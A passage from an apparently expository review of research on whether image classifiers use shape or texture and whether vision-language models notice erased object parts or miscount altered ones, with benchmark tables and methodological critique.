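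Training on images with randomly replaced textures, training on adversarially altered images, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer are all meant to reduce texture bias. Each method made networks choose shape much more often in the cue-conflict test but raised the configural shape score modestly at most. Across all 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64.

A network can choose shape more often because it represents shape better or only because it has become worse at using texture. In the extreme case, a network that makes one correct shape choice in 100 trials, and no correct texture choices, has a shape bias of 100%. Doshi and colleagues therefore used a corrected measure, the square root of (shape choices / shape and texture choices) × (shape choices / all trials), which gives this network √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1. But even the corrected measure gives a higher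 score to a network that ignores texture. A network with 40 correct shape choices in 100 trials and no texture choices gets √(1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.63, while one with 40 of each and 20 errors gets √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.45, although both recognise shape equally often.

### Removing one kind of feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the cue-conflict test altogether. They point out that its "textures" also contain colours and pieces of contour, so a network that relies on them may be using local shape. The texture also fills the background, so it covers a larger area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

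Doshi and colleagues found evidence for the point about backgrounds when they tested the 86 models on cue-conflict images without background texture. Shape bias rose consistently, and for ordinary networks it rose about as much as it would have from training on replaced textures.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose from a list of written names. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy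 on the original photographs.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
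| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with smoothed textures but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, but that training can change this, since modern training more than doubled the same network's score. CLIP came closest to people in every condition except greyscale, where EfficientNet kept slightly more of its accuracy. The pattern also varied with subject matter, as networks trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture.

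The manipulations were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between shape and texture. By the team's measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both would lose more from the shuffle. The team found that networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. However, it acknowledges that no filter isolates one feature completely and that shuffling adds block-like artefacts.

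The finer shuffle is also a poor test of configuration, because the tiles are only about 37 pixels wide. Roughly 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches would lie entirely within one tile, compared with more than 40% in the 3 by 3 version. The shuffle would cut up most patches even for BagNet-33, which ignores arrangement. The fall to 28% therefore shows that the ResNet depends on intact local structure, but doesn't show that it uses the positions of an animal's head and legs.

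With larger tiles, the basic ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy and people lost less than 4%. But a tile 75 pixels wide can show a dog's whole face, which is enough to choose "dog" from 16 categories, so these results don't necessarily contradict Baker and Elder's finding that people care more about arrangement than the network does. Viewers can't use this shortcut with silhouettes, and it doesn't help with the anagrams because both pictures contain the same pieces.

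The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to call the local patterns that CNNs use. Geirhos and colleagues counted them as texture, and Burgert and colleagues count many of them as local shape. Neither account implies that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies much on the overall arrangement, and the model got 12 of 72 pairs correct, which suggests that it doesn't.

### Whether arrangement helps when parts are missing

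A model that represents how parts fit together might do better when some are missing, because the remaining parts are still in the right places relative to each other. Using the positions of parts helped the voting model of Zhu and colleagues more when vehicles were heavily occluded. But a model could depend so much on the complete arrangement that losing a central part does more harm, as in the invented bird with no torso.

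Doshi and colleagues compared the configural shape score with four other measures. It had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise and 0.76 with relying on the object more than the background. The other two measures concern spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make up an image, and their correlations with the score were 0.73 and 0.83. Shape bias predicted all four less well. None of the four measures involves removing a named part of an object. The models with high scores are also often large and trained on a lot of data, which could improve results on all five measures.

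*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) comes closer to testing missing parts, because its pictures show objects only as fragments. Some pictures use short line segments that follow the object's contour, and others use dots, which have no direction. The difference in accuracy between the two, called the integration bias, measures how much a model gains from joining the segments. Models trained on more data had a larger integration bias, and a larger bias went with higher accuracy and better robustness. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, was almost indistinguishable from people at the task. Training models to integrate contours also gave them a stronger shape bias than training them on shape did. Joining neighbouring segments is still different from knowing where a leg belongs, and the fragments outline a complete object rather than one with a part missing.

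In *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) vary the amount of information and the configuration of parts in separate experiments with people and models. Their objects are clouds of points sampled from three-dimensional surfaces, so the study doesn't cover photograph classifiers.

No published study seems to have measured both the configural shape score and the effect of erasing named parts on the same image classifiers. The earlier results with blacked-out patches suggest that a classifier can tolerate missing parts and still score poorly on configural shape, since supervised ViTs kept most of their labels with half of the image gone, but the supervised ViT-B/16 here got only 17 pairs right. However, these results may come from different checkpoints, and random patches are not parts. A direct test would run the 86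 models on photographs with heads, legs and wheels inpainted away, and compare models that are equally accurate on the intact photographs.

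## Vision-language models asked about a removed part

A classifier can correctly label a three-legged dog "golden retriever", but it can't indicate that a leg is missing. A vision-language model can attempt to identify both the dog and the missing leg.

Being good at naming an object that has a part missing could even make a model worse at reporting the missing part. The rest of a dog is enough to identify it, so a missing leg hardly matters. To report the missing leg, the model has to rely on what that one spot looks like, even though the rest of the picture suggests a dog and dogs usually have four legs.

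### 118 photographs with a part erased

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice a missing part. They chose photographs by hand, some their own and some from the internet, and erased one named part from each, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) or a set of drain holes. They made most of the edits with Nano Banana 2, Google's image-editing model, and the rest with an eraser tool. After they discarded edits that failed or looked unnatural, 118 images remained.

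Ten vision-language models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Each model had to write out its reasoning before it answered. Either "visible" answer counted as correct for the original photographs, but only "not visible" was correct for the edited ones, with the part removed.

| Model | Originals: right | Edited: "clearly visible" | Edited: "hard to see" | Edited: "not visible" (right) |
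|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6% | 27.1% | 2.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 24.6% | 16.9% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 46.6% | 0.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 26.3% | 24.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 29.7% | 22.0% | 48.3% |
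| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% |

On average, the models answered correctly for about 95% of the original images but only about 56% of the edited ones. The high scores on the originals mean little by themselves, because a model that always answered "clearly visible" would get 100%.

The "hard to see" option strongly affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest on the edited images, but most of its errors were "hard to see", and it claimed least often that the missing part was clearly visible. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher, but nearly all of its errors were "clearly visible", which is worse if someone is relying on the answer to inspect an aeroplane. A model that chooses "hard to see" whenever it is unsure also loses no points on the originals, but those answers always count as wrong on the edited images.

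With only 118 images, a score near 58% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the order of the models in the middle of the table is not very reliable. The difference between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues present the set as a way to show that the problem exists, not to rank the models.

They report no human scores, which is a more serious weakness. They checked the edits themselves, but they already knew which part should be missing. Someone who saw only the edited picture might also overlook a few missing drain holes. The edits could also favour some models over others. Google's Gemini models have the two highest scores, and a Google editor made most of the edits, though this may be a coincidence.

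Some of the wrong answers described the missing part as hidden behind something or outside the frame. They were still wrong because the question was whether the part was visible, not whether it existed. People also assume that a dog continues behind a fence, but they can't see the hidden part. Other wrong answers described details of parts that weren't there.

Guo and colleagues argue that a missing essential part is harder for models to report than a missing companion object, because an aeroplane without engines is much more unusual than a bathroom without a toothbrush. They point out that Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.0% and Qwen 3.5 Flash 75.6% on RH-Bench, an earlier test of whether models report things that aren't in the picture. But RH-Bench uses different images and questions, so the higher scores could have other causes. A better comparison would erase a part and a companion object of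 similar size from the same photograph.

### Detector results, cropping and longer reasoning

The team then tried to help the models by adding a simulated result from an object detector, a program that searches an image for named things. The result was always a low-confidence report that the detector had not found the part. In some trials, the team included it with the question. In others, they gave it after the model's first answer and asked the model to answer again.

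The average score rose from 56% to 66% when the result came with the question and to 64% when it came afterwards. Qwen 3.5 Plus gained the most, rising from 48.3% to 73.7% when the result came after the question. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 70.3% to 66.9% in the same version, a difference of only four images. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 82.2%, the highest score in any version of the test.

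Guo and colleagues interpret the remaining errors as a sign that the mistake is deeply embedded in the models and resists correction. However, a detector's failure to find a part is often weak evidence that the part is missing, as their own results with two real detectors show. At its default threshold, OWLv2 found nothing in 52.6% of the original images, which did contain the part, and in 83.8% of the edited images. A "not found" from OWLv2 therefore multiplies the odds that the part is missing by only 83.8 / 52.6, or about 1.6. For the other detector, YOLOE, which found just 8% of the parts in the originals, the factor is about 1.06.

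A model could reasonably give little weight to such a result, since the models had no information about how reliable the simulated detector was. The team also used the detector only with edited images, so we can't tell whether the models that improved had re-examined the image or just copied the detector's result. Giving the models the same result with the original images, where it would be false, would distinguish between these explanations.

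The detectors OWLv2 and YOLOE did worse at the task than the vision-language models. OWLv2 finds more parts when its threshold is lowered, but at a setting where it found 80.5% of the parts in the original images, it was correct on only 41.5% of the edited ones. With the best possible threshold, OWLv2 was correct on 65.7% of all the images and YOLOE on 61.0%. The weakest vision-language models averaged about 71% over the two sets.

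The detectors also made a different kind of error, which Guo and colleagues attribute to weak detection rather than to an expectation that the part must be there. In one picture with the drain holes removed, OWLv2 labeled the hole in a bubbler as a drain hole. YOLOE failed to detect some parts even in the unedited pictures at any reasonable threshold.

Letting a model crop the image, adjust its brightness and contrast, or turn it into pure black and white helped little. With these tools, Gemini 3 Flash Preview rose from 70.3% to 75.2% and Qwen 3.5 Flash from 47.5% to 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at 48.3%. In one case, a model zoomed in on an aeroplane's tail and the enlarged picture clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but the model answered that the crop had cut it off.

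More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.2 scored 65.3% with no reasoning, 66.1% with a little and 57.6% at each of the two highest settings. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17 for the largest difference). The kind of error also changed. Between no reasoning and the highest setting, "clearly visible" answers fell from 26.3% to 20.3% and "hard to see" answers rose from 8.5% to 22.0%. Longer reasoning seems to have made the model more hesitant, which the scoring counts as an error.

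Although NegAwareQwen was fine-tuned on pictures with more obvious missing parts, it was right about only 42.5% of the edited images, a lower score than any of the ten models in the table.

### Counting parts

In two other studies, models have to count an object's parts. A wrong count is more informative than a wrong "visible" because it may match the number of parts the object normally has. But both studies add parts as well as remove them, so their overall scores don't measure how well models notice missing parts.

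In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five were right every time on a set of unaltered pictures, but they averaged only 2.12% accuracy on the animals with an extra leg. Of the wrong answers, 94.14% were the animal's normal number of legs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

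None of the animals in this test had a leg removed. Some of the study's other tasks do remove parts of familiar things, such as stars from national flags and pieces from chessboards, but their accuracy figures combine removals with additions or replacements. The study gives separate figures for one other task, in which the models had to count the marks in one cell of a grid whose other cells followed a regular pattern. They were right 17.3% of the time when the cell was missing a mark and 27.6% when it had an extra or different one. The researchers had invented the patterns, so the models' expectation came from the surrounding cells.

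*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of objects and reported separate results for removed and added parts. The researchers generated pictures of 379 subjects, from dogs to national flags, then altered the number of one part to make 554 pairs. One pair shows a giraffe with one head and the same giraffe with five, and another shows a gecko with four legs and with one. The models chose the count from four options.

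Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the normal pictures (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B had the highest accuracy on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture. Everyone had first passed a ten-picture test with six altered pictures, so they had practice with unusual counts. A single unprepared person would probably do somewhat worse, but this could hardly account for a gap of 48 points.

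When the models answered wrongly about altered pictures, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Random errors would have matched it only a third of the time, since it was always one of the three wrong options. When the models had to give a number without any options, the usual count still made up about 74% of their errors.

The models gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, depending on how many were removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A model can detect an extra leg in the picture, whereas a missing leg leaves only a gap, and the rest of the animal is still good evidence that it is a kind that has four legs.

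CounterCount tested mostly newer models than Vo and colleagues did, and many of its additions are easier to spot than a fifth leg among four. These differences may explain why its rates for added parts are low while Vo and colleagues found near-total failure with one extra leg. They also mean that neither the 2.12% nor the 49.5% is a good estimate of how often models notice a missing part.

### Whether the models encode the right count

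A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses them to produce the answer. A wrong count could occur because the encoder did not capture the unusual number of parts, or because the language model did not use that information.

Alzahrani and colleagues first replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". The answers barely changed, so the usual count doesn't depend on the name in the question. The models recognise the parrot in the picture, and this seems to be enough to trigger the usual count.

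They then tried four ways of making the models rely more on the picture.

| Change | Models tested | Rise in accuracy on altered pictures | Fall in usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Warn that some pictures have unrealistic counts | 16 | 4.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Allow reasoning before the answer | 4 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
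| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The last row is the main evidence that models encode more than they use. Attention gives each patch a weight when the model produces its answer. The patches that showed the relevant parts had more weight on average when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B. This alone doesn't show that low attention causes errors, since large, clear parts may both receive more attention and be easier to count.

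So the team increased the weights directly. They added ln(α) to each relevant patch's match score, s, which multiplies e^s by α before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the relevant patches start with 10% of the weight and the others with 90%, setting α = 3 raises the relevant patches' share to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The team did this in 5% to 10% of the attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights. In some versions, they also hid all the other patches from those heads.

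All 14 models improved. The change adds no information from the picture, so some of the evidence for the right count must already have been in the model. But the 3.3-point gain recovers only a small part of the fall from 91.6% to 49.5%, and even that gain is overstated, because the team tried 12 settings on each model and kept the best. The method also needs someone to mark the relevant region in advance, and it's less clear how it would help with a removed leg, which leaves no pixels of its own to attend to.

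Vo and colleagues looked more directly for the right count inside LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model that combines a SigLIP vision encoder with a language model of half a billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the model's internal activations. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time with the encoder's output and 89.08% with the last layer of the language model. The complete model was right only 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

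This suggests that information about the fifth leg reached the last layer without affecting the answer. However, the images of five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of machine editing that the four-legged ones presumably had not. The classifier, which was trained on 5,598 images, may have learned to detect traces of that edit instead of the leg. Testing it on four-legged animals with some other edit would show whether this happened.

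Second, the small model was also bad at counting when no prior knowledge was involved. With four or five plain rectangles, the linear classifier on the encoder's output was 99.42% accurate, but the complete model was only 65.52% accurate. Some of its failure with animals therefore comes from a general difficulty in turning what it encodes into a number.

### When an object loses its name

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) returned to the first task, which is keeping a label. They removed parts of an object one after another and asked people and models whether its name still applied.

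The original pictures showed 90 objects: 30 familiar ones, such as a chair or a golden retriever, 30 mixtures, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 invented ones that resemble nothing real. Each object had a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for the chair. Image generators then altered the objects in steps, changing only one kind of feature in each sequence, such as texture, shape or the number of parts. The sequences for part removal usually ended after about 16 steps, when nothing was left to remove.

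Thirty participants saw the original and an altered version, and rated their agreement that both could have the same made-up name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They gave 2,400 ratings in total. The five models were Qwen2-VL, Idefics3, Molmo2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small or no longer new.

Ratings from both people and models fell much more for added parts, removed parts and deformed shapes than for changes of colour. As parts were removed, however, the models' ratings fell later than people's. By the tenth step, the average human rating was below 3, meaning that people at least somewhat disagreed that the name still applied, while most of the models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Some model ratings fell to between 1 and 2 near the end of the sequences.

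For part removal alone, the rank correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.46 for Idefics3 to 0.93 for GPT-4o mini. Each correlation is based on only eight levels of removal and measures whether the ratings fall in the same order, not whether they're equally high. A model can therefore correlate almost perfectly with people and still accept the object's name well past the level of removal at which people reject it.

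By the last step, people rated invented objects about two points lower than familiar ones across all the kinds of alteration. The models made little distinction between the two. Tür and colleagues connect this to the theory that people think of a familiar category as having a hidden nature that survives changes to its appearance. A dog remains a dog after losing a leg, but people know a newly invented object only by how it looks.

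There is no correct answer to when a blomwich stops being a blomwich, so these differences aren't errors in the way that a wrong leg count is. But some of the high ratings can't be reasonable. When the team showed Qwen2-VL pictures of two completely different objects, it gave a rating of 6 about 30% of the time. The human participants saw five such pairs as an attention check, and all of them disagreed every time. At least in Qwen2-VL, the high ratings come partly from a tendency to agree with the question.

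The researchers checked 100 of the edits and found that 18 had failed or changed something else as well, for example by removing one part and adding another. These errors make all the ratings less precise, but they don't explain why the models' ratings were higher, because people and models judged the same pictures.

### Learned expectation or weak perception

Learned expectation clearly plays a large part in the counting errors, because the wrong answers cluster on the usual number and making the object harder to recognise makes these errors less common. Vo and colleagues found a larger effect than CounterCount did. When they removed the backgrounds from the pictures in all seven of their tasks, which also covered subjects such as logos and chessboards, the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%.

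However, average accuracy rose only from 17.1% to 38.1%. The usual answers fell by about 41 points and the right ones rose by 21, so nearly half of the lost usual answers turned into other mistakes. We would expect this if recognising the object supplies a ready answer and the models often can't count accurately without it. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures also fell from 69% when the right count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, which is a sign of weak perception.

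The two causes also reinforce each other, because it makes sense to rely more on what is usual when the picture is unclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that an aeroplane in a photograph has visible engines. If what it detects under the wings is 20 times as likely when the engines are missing as when they are present, the odds are still about 5 to 1 that they are present. With sharper perception, that ratio might be 1,000, which would outweigh the same initial expectation and make the odds about 10 to 1 that the engines are missing.

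If a model relies on what is usual because pictures are unclear, a warning that some pictures are altered should make it do so less. In CounterCount, such a warning raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The models' reliance on expectation is therefore hard to defend as sensible, unless they detect the parts very poorly.

The errors in MissingBench-Verified are harder to attribute. "Visible" is the expected answer, but a model that tended to agree with any question would also choose it. Mohammad and Younis controlled for this with erased companion objects by also asking about an unrelated absent object, and the same control would work here. A model that reports a propeller on a jet missing only its engines is probably just agreeing with the question. The detectors' failures on the originals also suggest that some parts are hard to find even when present.

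Learned expectation explains less in the Dax study than in the others. The models had not learned how many parts the invented object should have, yet they kept using its name much longer than people did. More likely causes are a tendency to agree and a coarse comparison of the two pictures.
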